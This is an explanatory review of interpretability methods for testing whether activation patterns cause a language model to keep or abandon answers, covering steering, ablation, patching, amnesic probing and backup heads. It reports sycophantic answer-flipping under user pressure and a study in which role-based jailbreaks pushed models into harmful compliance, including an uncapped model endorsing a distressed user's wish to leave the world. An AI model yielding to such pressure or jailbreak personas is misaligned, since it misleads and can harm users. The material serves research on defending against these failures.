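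To find out whether the model uses this information when it keeps or abandons an answer, a researcher has to change the activations and repeat the stability test on the same questions.

### Three ways to change an activation

Let $v$ be the pattern's direction, scaled to length 1, so that $v \cdot h$ is the strength of the pattern in activation $h$. The last column shows what each method does to $h = (3, 1)$ when $v = (1, 0)$:

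| Method | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$ | (0, 1) |
| Steering with $\alpha = 2$ | $h' = h + \alpha v$ | (5, 1) |
| Patching from a run with (1, 4) | $h' = h_{\text{other}}$ | (1, 4) |

Ablation removes the pattern to test whether the model's answers depend on it. If answers that usually stay the same when challenged start to change, the pattern was helping to keep them stable. Steering strengthens or weakens the pattern to test whether that is enough to change the outcome.

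Patching tests whether the difference between two real runs at one place in the model accounts for the difference in their outputs. It uses a value that the model produced itself, but it transfers everything else in that vector along with the pattern being tested, so Shi and colleagues' late-layer patches of factual answers could not isolate the effect of stability.

A researcher can avoid this by changing only the pattern's strength. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, set it to a chosen value $T$:

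$$h' = h + (T - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Setting $T = 0$ ablates the pattern. Setting $T = v \cdot h_{\text{other}}$ patches in its value from another run and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Steering can succeed without showing normal use

Adding a vector can change a model's answer even if the model never produces a similar vector itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this on two tasks in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* In one, they gave Llama ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. In a second version, they shuffled the translations, so "dog" might appear with "gato". They built a steering vector from runs on correct prompts and added it to runs on shuffled ones. In the other task, Qwen had to put present-tense verbs into the past tense.

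If the vector worked by recreating the model's normal state on a correct prompt, then patching in the activation from the correct prompt at the same layer should also work, and so should a steering vector only as long as the natural difference between the two activations. But patching one layer produced less than 2% of the effect of patching that layer and all later ones, and a vector of the natural length was similarly ineffective. The successful vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and they produced 54% and 82% of the full patching effect, respectively.

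Shih and colleagues chose these two cases because steering worked well in them, so the results do not show how common such oversized pushes are. But they do show that steering can work even when the model normally does something else.

Another experiment in the same paper provides stronger evidence that the model uses the pattern. The researchers fine-tuned a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then edited the activation at a written state so that it encoded a different state, without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had only pushed the model towards one fixed answer.

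A stability study can use a similar test. If a pattern represents how settled an answer is, strengthening it should make both "True" and "False" answers harder to flip. If only the "True" answers become more stable, the change may just be pushing the model towards "True".

### Fix the prediction and the controls first

Before intervening, the researcher should write down the expected result, for example that the model will abandon fewer right answers after "Are you sure?" when the pattern is added and more when it is removed. Without a written prediction, almost any change could count as a success.

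*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives a good example of how to choose and test steering vectors. For each of seven behaviours in four models, Raj built a steering vector from one set of examples and used a second set to choose the layer. Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect on the second set while keeping the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within a limit. Raj then fixed these choices and tested them on new data. The effects on the second set and the new data had a rank correlation of 0.945.

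The same vector can be a large change at one layer and a small one at another, so Raj also reports the dose relative to the average length of the activations:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{\text{average } \lVert h \rVert}$$

Adding a vector of length 5 is a 10% change where activations have an average length of 50, but a 2.5% change where the average is 200. Testing several lengths in both directions shows whether the effect grows with length and reverses with direction. Adding a vector of length zero tests the code, because it should reproduce the unmodified output exactly.

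Random vectors of equal length show how much of the effect any change of that size would produce. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five of them and reports that the average effects hardly depend on which one is used for comparison. Unrelated but meaningful directions are a stricter control, because most random directions have little to do with anything the model computes. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, Llama responded selectively to the task's own vector, but Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same length. Raj found that the real vectors did substantially better than both vectors built from shuffled labels and vectors matched for how much they disturb unrelated outputs.

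The effect also depends on where the model is steered. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering the attention heads worked best at reducing switches to wrong answers, while steering the feed-forward parts of the layers sometimes did worse than no steering.

Runs with and without the intervention must use the same numerical precision and software. Huang and colleagues' results on steering moral reasoning were hard to interpret because they quantised only the steered models, which lowered their numerical precision. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that scores were consistently 2–3% worse with one software library than with another. In Lee's study, even changing the batch size, the number of prompts processed together, changed some of the first answers. This happened on questions where two options were nearly tied, which are also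 likely to be the least stable.

Finally, the test needs a limit on side effects. Raj's settings had to improve the behaviour on new data without lowering accuracy on any benchmark by more than a set limit. The share of settings that passed was 37.5% with a limit of 1 percentage point, 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5 points.

Some of the failures at the 1-point limit may be noise, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. Suppose a vector turns 2.5% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 2.5% from wrong to right. Accuracy doesn't change, but the lower end of the interval is about −1.1 points, so the vector fails. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks.

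### Fewer flips can mean more repetition

Making a model repeat itself is an easy way to reduce flips. In this invented example, a model answers 200 questions, 120 of them correctly, and the user then asks "Are you sure?" In a separate test, the user gives evidence for the right answer instead.

| Outcome | No steering | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 30 of 120 | 2 of 120 | 10 of 120 |
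| Wrong answers corrected | 24 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| All flips | 27% | 1.5% | 17% |
| Final accuracy | 57% | 59.5% | 67% |
| Wrong answers corrected after evidence | 60 of 80 | 4 of 80 | 59 of 80 |
| Replies that copy the first reply | 5% | 96% | 6% |

Vector A makes the model repeat its first reply regardless of the evidence, so it looks much better than vector B if the researcher counts only flips. It also raises final accuracy slightly, because the model had been changing right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Vector B leaves more flips, but most of those it removes are harmful.

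Lee's steering of Qwen3-4B resembled steering with vector A. Lee's vector was the difference between the model's average activations, just after the challenge, when it kept a right answer and when it abandoned one. At the effective dose, the share of right answers abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. Random vectors of the same length had no systematic effect, so the result was specific to this direction.

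In Qwen3-8B, the vector reduced abandoned answers only from 4.8% to 3.2% at best, and random vectors also changed both kinds of flip. In OLMo-2 7B, the vector did no better than a random one.

In the Qwen tests, the model had to give its final answer immediately after the challenge. Lee found that a similar restriction reduced corrections. Without steering, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers when it could use up to 1,024 tokens to reply, but 12.3% when it could use up to 96. When replies were shortened, but not otherwise, a probe trained to predict which wrong answers the model would correct also predicted which right answers it would abandon, and improved on confidence as a predictor. Keeping and correcting answers may therefore be easier to separate when the model has room to reason, which the steering tests on Qwen didn't allow.

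*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off between resisting pressure and accepting evidence. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset reduced the share of right answers it abandoned by 32.9 percentage points, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing a reference note by 53.7 points.

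To look for the cause, Ma and colleagues recorded how pressure and evidence each changed the activations. The two average changes had a cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84, depending on the model and dataset. They interpret this similarity as a shared mechanism. But they measured both changes against a run with no second message, so some of the similarity may reflect only the presence of a second message.

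Ma and colleagues' patching experiment is better evidence of use. They copied the activations of the components most involved in yielding from runs with pressure into runs without it, and did the same for updating with evidence. Patching the 5,000 highest-ranked components reproduced 63 to 85% of the change in the margin between the right and wrong answers, while patching random sets of the same size reproduced almost none of it. Steering one behavior without affecting the other was harder. When they removed each steering direction's overlap with the other, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

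Other studies show why fluency and ordinary agreement need separate checks. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a vector meant to reduce sycophancy also reduced agreement with correct statements of hard facts. Agreement fell by 3% with the casual style of prompt used to build the vector and by 30% with a neutral style, so testing only the casual style would have missed most of the effect. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a steered model that, instead of simply affirming an elementary mathematical truth, denied having "the ability to disagree or disagree" with it.

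### The Assistant Axis

In a January 2026 study, Lu and colleagues tried to stabilise a model's character rather than its answers. Chat models normally speak as a helpful assistant, but some conversations draw them into playing other characters. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that measures how far a model is from its usual character.

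They asked each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Five prompts per role and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies for each role. Another language model judged how fully each reply adopted the role. Lu and colleagues kept the replies that did and averaged their activations into role vectors. They also averaged the activations from replies in the model's default character. The Assistant Axis is the difference

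$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

where $\bar{h}_r$ is the vector for role $r$ and $R$ is the number of roles that the model adopted fully. This axis was close to the direction along which the role vectors varied most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

A reply's position is the projection of its average activation onto the axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The text of the latest user message predicted the next reply's position well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly ($R^2$ of 0.10). Persona drift, as Lu and colleagues call it, therefore seems to depend mostly on the latest user message rather than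 build up gradually over a long conversation.

To relate position to later behaviour, they used two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played a role and answered a harmless question. In the second, the user made a harmful request. They paired each of 2,750 first turns with 440 different requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. Position therefore accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful replies.

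This link is only a correlation. The role instruction was still part of the conversation when the harmful request arrived, so it could have caused both the position and the compliance. Roles at about the same distance from the Assistant also led to different behavior, as the model gave more harmful replies as a "demon" than as an "angel".

The interventions used 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. These prompts gave the model a harmful role. Without steering, the jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a role. Steering towards the Assistant end lowered the rate, and steering away raised it slightly.

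Ordinary steering changes every activation, including those that are already normal. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which only acts when the projection falls below a threshold $\tau$. With $v$ as the axis scaled to length 1,

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds $1.5v$ and the projection becomes 2. If the projection is already 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

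The best threshold was the 25th percentile of projections in the role-playing data. This was close to the average for normal Assistant replies, so the cap must also adjust a good share of those. Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. The starting rates were 65 to 89%, so about 26 to 35% of replies would still be harmful. The researchers also tested instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They found no overall loss in performance, and some scores improved slightly.

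These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks. They also added up the changes across the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. None of the four benchmarks tests role-play or creative writing, where a cap on leaving the Assistant character seems most likely to do harm, since requests for a specific authorial voice were among the messages that moved the models away from the Assistant end.

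The researchers also replayed a few conversations with the same user messages and the cap on. In one, the uncapped Llama model had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped model recognised the distress and encouraged the user to contact other people.

Capping changed the models' replies to jailbreaks, which is interventional evidence that their behaviour depends on this direction. But Lu and colleagues did not apply capping in the two-turn conversations where they measured the correlation, so the study does not show that position along the direction explains that correlation.

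Persona stability and answer stability both describe how well a model's behaviour withstands pressure, but Lu and colleagues measured how often replies were harmful, not whether the model kept the same answer to a question. A model can remain a polite assistant while giving up its correct answer about Marseille. Apologising and agreeing with the user are common assistant behaviour, so capping might make the model change its answers more often. Asking "Are you sure?" with and without the cap would test this.

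### Two steering studies with different results

Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, such as when one asks for bullet points and the other for numbered lists. Llama-3.1-8B followed either kind of instruction alone more than 94% of the time, but in a conflict it followed the developer 10% of the time.

Linear probes at the last token of the prompt predicted which side would win. The best direction reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 80% for a classifier that used only the type of conflict and how the prompt was worded.

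The researchers tested steering on four conflicts, each run both ways, with 96 replies for each of the eight combinations. They trained one probe per conflict and averaged the four probes' directions. Before steering, the model followed the developer in 13.2% of usable replies. Adding the average direction raised this to 39.5% at a dose of 5, 45.6% at 6 and 53.0% at 7. The effect then levelled off, and by a dose of 10 the model often repeated itself. When each probe's direction was added separately at a dose of 5, the rate was only 11 to 26%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 15.6%.

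With another vector, 98.3% of replies were repetition loops, yet the automatic checks counted 27.6% of all replies as following the developer. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore excluded broken replies and counted only the usable ones.

A smaller problem is that the filter must have removed more replies from the combinations where steering worked. Six of the eight combinations exceeded 65% at the best dose, and the published figures imply an average of at least 59% across all eight, yet the overall rate was 53.0%. Some apparently usable replies were also poor. When the developer required the present tense and the user required the past tense, one steered reply used the future tense and told the user that saving money was impossible. The checker accepted it because it contained few past-tense verbs.

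Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, had a different goal and much less success. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, loops through its 48 layers four times for every token. On logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted, with an AUROC of 0.758, whether the final answer would be right. Much of that score could have come from differences in difficulty between questions, but on a second set of questions the probe also ranked a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time.

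Kirin then tried to make the model answer correctly more often, with directions from earlier probes of the same model. There were seven ways of choosing the direction:

- the probe's weights
- a rescaled version of those weights
- the difference between the average activations for successful and unsuccessful answers
- the direction that most increases a probe's score
- the output of a small added network derived from a classifier
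- the output of one trained to make the correct answer more likely
- the output of one trained by trial and error to earn a reward for success

All the basic checks passed. A steering dose of zero reproduced the original text, and larger doses had larger effects, which lasted about 32 tokens. But none of the seven methods consistently improved success on new questions. The network trained by trial and error earned more reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it produced 23 successes in 48 attempts, compared with 22 for a random direction and 21 without steering.

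These tests were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and several used only six tasks. The doses were also low. In the basic tests, Kirin added at most 0.02 times a direction of length 1, while the Llama study added 7 times a direction of that length. However, the scale of the activations may differ between the models.

The goals also differed in difficulty. Llama could already follow both instructions, so steering only had to change which one it followed. Ouro had to produce the right answer, which is different for each question, and one fixed direction cannot contain all those answers. Making a model keep its answer is more like the goal for Llama, because the model can already keep or change it.

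### Reading and intervening need different directions

A probe's weights are chosen to separate two groups, while a steering vector has to change what the later layers do. In the earlier example, the first entry of an activation was the property plus noise, and the second was the noise alone. The best weights for reading the property were $(1, -1)$, but changing the property moves the activation along $(1, 0)$.

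To raise the probe's score by 1, a researcher could add either $(1, 0)$ or the shorter vector $(0.5, -0.5)$. Because the second entry contains only noise, adding $(0.5, -0.5)$ raises the property by 1 but also lowers the noise by 0.5. If the noise is something the model uses, such as how familiar the topic is, steering along the probe's weights changes that too.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the reading direction a filter and the direction in which activations move a pattern, a narrower use of "pattern" than in the rest of this discussion. In a test on Waterbirds, an image dataset, results improved steadily as the researchers moved from the first direction towards the second. Mehrafarin and Konstas convert one into the other by multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how the entries vary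 together:

$$a = \text{Cov}(h)\, w$$

In the example, if the property has variance $p^2$ and the noise has variance $s^2$ and is independent of it,

$$\begin{pmatrix} p^2 + s^2 & s^2 \\ s^2 & s^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} p^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which points along $(1, 0)$, as it should.

The direction that read conflicts best in Llama went the opposite way. Balp-Straffon and colleagues obtained it by multiplying the difference between the group averages by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix. Suppose the groups differ by 1 in an entry with variance 100, and by 0.1 in an entry with variance 0.01. If the entries vary independently, their weights are $1/100 = 0.01$ and $0.1/0.01 = 10$. These weights are sensible for reading, because the second entry separates the groups more reliably. But a steering vector with these weights changes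 almost only the second entry, where the group averages differ by a tenth as much as in the first.

This explains how the most accurate direction could steer poorly, but not why an average of four probes worked, since each of those was also a reading direction. Averaging may have helped by canceling what is specific to each conflict. If each probe has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a shared direction and the remaining parts are unrelated, the average of four has a similarity of about 0.76. The steering tests did not include the plain difference between group averages, so we can't tell whether it would have worked even better. That difference also failed in Kirin's tests.

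Probe accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a steering direction, and the researcher should compare candidates by steering on validation questions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the distance separating positive and negative examples and how well steering worked across 50 behaviours. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes a pilot test of steering the events in generated stories. Gemma had the most accurate probes but did not respond as intended, while OLMo responded in both directions. OLMo's activations also added the most to predictions from the text alone. This added predictive value may be a better guide to steering than accuracy, although two models are far too few to establish this.

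## Interpret disagreement between prediction and intervention

Prediction and intervention tests often disagree because the direction used to read a pattern can differ from the one needed to change it. A probe may predict which answers will flip even though changing the pattern it found has no effect on the flips. Changing a pattern can also affect the flips when the probe doesn't predict them. This table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of results, followed by the alternatives.

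| | Changing the pattern changes stability | Changing the pattern leaves stability the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern predicts stability | The model probably uses the pattern when it keeps or abandons an answer. Or the intervention worked through a route that the model doesn't normally use. | The pattern is probably a by-product of whatever makes answers stable. Or the model has other copies of it, later layers compensate, or the researcher changed the wrong layer or direction. |
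| Pattern does not predict stability | The model may depend on a pattern that hardly varies between questions or that the probe reads badly. Or the intervention produced an effect with no counterpart in normal runs. | There is no evidence of a link. Or both tests were too weak to find one. |

Waldis and colleagues found a weak link between information at the text tokens and the model's answers, which puts their result in the bottom row. They did not change that information, so the result could go in either cell of that row.

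Most research on these disagreements measured whether an answer changed, not whether it became more or less stable. The same problems affect stability tests, which use the same interventions and count how often the answer changes.

### Readable but without effect

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) chose a task where they knew exactly what information a model needs. They trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets such as `([{}])`, where each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open. The models had two layers, each with one attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens. The models produced the correct closing bracket at least 98% of the time, even when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

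Sharma and colleagues looked for three quantities. Depth is the number of open brackets. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs. The top of the stack is the most recent bracket still open, and it alone determines which closing bracket is correct. Depth is not enough to determine this, because it is 3 after both `([{` and `{{[`, but the first string needs `}` next and the second needs `]`.

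Probes could decode all three, though not equally well. In the base model, a probe identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. The depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67, and the distance probe's correlated with the true distance at 0.35. Distance barely counts as decodable, because the probe's $R^2$ was −0.17, which means that always guessing the average would have given smaller squared errors.

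The researchers then removed the depth directions from the residual stream of four models trained on harder versions of the task, and accuracy did not fall at all. For distance, they removed subspaces of several sizes from the base model's 64-dimensional stream and compared the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size:

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
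|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

The results for the top of the stack were different. In the second layer, a closing bracket directed about 98% of its attention to the matching open bracket. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

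This is close to a clean dissociation. Changing the quantity that the task requires has a huge effect, while changing the others has almost none. Random changes of the same size do cause damage, so the test could have detected damage from the others.

But Sharma and colleagues tested depth and distance by removing them from the residual stream, and top of stack by blocking attention. Removing the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. A researcher who had tried only the removal might have concluded that the model doesn't use top of stack, the one quantity it certainly needs.

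Another possible explanation for the depth and distance results is in the paper's appendix. The probe's directions may help the model find the right bracket, even though they appeared to have no effect in the residual stream. When Sharma and colleagues removed these directions from the vectors that determine where each token attends, attention to the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 points. However, they report no random baseline for this test, so another removal of the same size might have done similar damage.

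The accuracy measure also limits what the null result for depth shows. In these strings, depth determines when the string may end and when a bracket must close, but the researchers scored only the choice of closing bracket.

### Amnesic probing

The practice of removing the information a probe detects and watching how the model's behaviour changes goes back to *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020). They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's internal representations, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than guessing the most common label. If BERT then predicted words less accurately than it did after they removed the same number of random directions, they concluded that it had been using the property.

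Before any removal, BERT identified about 94% of words correctly in the main test, in which the words themselves were visible to it. Four of the six properties show the range of results:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
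| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but removing this information did not lower BERT's performance. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, the same kind of removal lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions, so the null result depended on the task.

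Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy was almost unrelated to a property's importance (a rank correlation of about 0.09). With only six properties, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. The phrase result is better evidence that a readable property can go unused.

To remove grammatical relations from BERT's activations, Elazar and colleagues took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, which destroyed nearly all the information in them. Removing random dimensions instead was almost as harmful. As another check, they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

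Two later methods remove less than the original. Mean projection deletes only the directions that separate the class averages, and LEACE is designed to remove all linearly readable information about the target property while changing the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the full procedure with each. Unlike the original method, both methods passed the information control tests in two settings.

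Removal can also be incomplete. Suppose one entry of an activation is 1 or −1 for stable answers and 0 for unstable ones, with 1 and −1 equally common. The average is 0 in both groups, so no linear probe can use this entry, and methods that remove only what linear probes can use do not change it. A later layer that responds to large values of either sign could still use it.

### Copies and compensation

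A second route for information can hide the effect of blocking the first, as another experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows. They trained four small transformers to match a verb to its subject. In three, blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also moved some information about the subject through its first layer, so blocking the second layer alone was not enough to do this, but blocking both layers made accuracy collapse.

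In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a large language model, another layer compensated.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" over "John" by 2.57 logits. Earlier work had identified three attention heads that help produce the right name. Removing all three changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

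To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much damage removing each head does in the intact model, then measure it again with the main heads already gone. Removing a backup does more damage the second time. Using this increase to identify the known backups gave an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC was about 0.40, so the backups were specific to the original main heads.

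In a stability study, if removing the pattern does not make the answer flip more often, the researcher can likewise keep it removed and look for components that now matter more for keeping the answer the same.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. They argue that the later components were already opposing the signal, and that removing it ends the opposition. Their test used true/false statements like the one about Marseille. They set a key neuron to various strengths $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. Then they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the model's margin for the right answer:

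$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ acts as a counterweight to the pattern. Suppose the pattern adds 5 to the margin at full strength, and a counterweight with $\gamma_r = -3$ subtracts 3 when the pattern is at full strength and nothing when it is absent. Removing the pattern then lowers the margin by 2 instead of 5. The counterweight's contribution rises from −3 to 0, which looks like a repair even though the way the component responds to the pattern hasn't changed.

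In four models, 68 of the 81 components tested had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half-strengths well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then jump. The proportion of counterweights may not hold more widely, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood.

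Both accounts may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one by one from Pythia-410M. As it did, backup heads contributed more and more, and the heads that normally suppress the answer suppressed it less. On either account, a small effect from an intervention understates the pattern's direct effect.

If other parts of the model compensate for an intervention, that explains a small effect better than it explains no effect at all. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that compensation in Pythia-1B was imperfect, and removing an attention head usually left a small but noticeable change in the logits. Researchers should therefore measure the answer's margin over the alternatives as well as count how often the answer changes, since the margin can fall from 4 to 3 without changing the answer. They should also try several strengths and layers.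 They may still find no effect. Kirin tried seven ways of steering a looped model and all of them failed, although a probe could predict the model's success.

### Effective but hard to read

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives an example of the opposite mismatch in a vision transformer, which processes images and is not a language model. Huang and Chang trained the 12-layer model to count between one and ten simple shapes. The model divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. A separate token, CLS, collects information from the patches and supplies the final answer.

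One image contained a square and a rectangle, and the other contained only the square. Huang and Chang copied the square's activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. Although the square is the same in both images, doing this in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. Linear probes on tokens like the square's predicted the total count poorly at these layers.

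Across 20 pairs of images, Huang and Chang found that probes were more than 90% accurate in the final layers, but copying the tokens they read no longer had any effect there. Probes could read the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in layers near the end.

Each shape's token may contain only part of the count. In a test with three shapes, copying the rectangle's activation into the model's run on an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Such a token can influence the answer even if a probe can't read the total from it. The probe may also have been too weak, because it was linear and was trained on about 750 images for ten possible counts. Finally, the patch replaced the whole vector, so something other than the count may have caused the effect.

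Intervening on the shape tokens in the last layers has no effect because, after the last attention step, these tokens have no route to the answer, however much information they contain. A researcher studying stability can check for such a route before choosing where to intervene. A weak probe is not a good reason to skip the intervention, since patching whole activations can show where to look more closely.

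### A correct count beside a wrong answer

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) studied counting in five language models. When asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. But a linear probe on the last token predicted the right number with an $R^2$ above 0.99 from the first layer onwards in the smaller model. In the larger one, $R^2$ was still 0.93 at the final layer.

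Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly and then fail to express it. The probe results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they come from 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repeated words, that differed only in how many words they contained. The probe could have been detecting prompt length, which the model can represent without counting. Adding varying amounts of unrelated text before the list would separate prompt length from the count.

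Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to activations from earlier layers, to find where the wrong answer appears. In the 1B model, the highest-scoring number was 12 just before the feed-forward block of layer 14 and 8 just after it, for every list length tested from 8 to 15. Deleting that block's output never produced a correct count. It changed the answer from 8 to 16 for lists of 12 or 15 words, but left it at 8 for lists of 9 to 11.

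In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the output of a block at layer 26 with its average output on lists of different words. The model's answer for ten apples changed from 14 to 11, and its answer for eleven was correct. These blocks affect the error, but removing them does not reliably make the model give the correct count.

Ten runs always gave the same wrong answer, as greedy decoding guarantees, but changing the prompt often changed the answer. In the 3B model, five wordings of the instruction produced 14 once, 8 twice and the correct 10 twice. Replacing the spaces with commas, line breaks or vertical bars also produced 10. If probes can read the count equally well in all these versions, its presence cannot predict which ones fail. Venkatesh trained the probes on the original wording, so whether they can is untested.

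Venkatesh changed only the blocks that write the wrong answer, not the count that the probe reads, so it is unclear which cell of the table the count belongs in. A researcher could set the probed count to its value for a list of seven apples and see whether the answer changes.

### When a successful intervention misleads

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several standard intervention methods produce activations unlike those in normal runs. Shih and colleagues' oversized steering vectors are an extreme case of this problem.

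Their toy network shows how this can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. The activation has four entries, and one later unit fires only when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds $h_3 + h_4$. Class A inputs give $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, so the two sums are equal and the unit stays silent. It is silent for class B as well, whose inputs give $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B input gives

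$$(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$$

Now the sums are 1 and 0.5, so the unit fires and switches the network's decision to A. No real A input activates this unit.

Unusual activations are harmless if what is unusual about them doesn't affect later layers. Whether they are harmless can also depend on the context. Grant and colleagues extended the toy network so that the same edit produced class A in some contexts and an unintended third class in others. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their normal range and repeating it in different contexts. For stability, this means testing a steering vector on kinds of challenge that weren't used to choose it.

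A patch can have the same problem even when it copies values from a real run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden value varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

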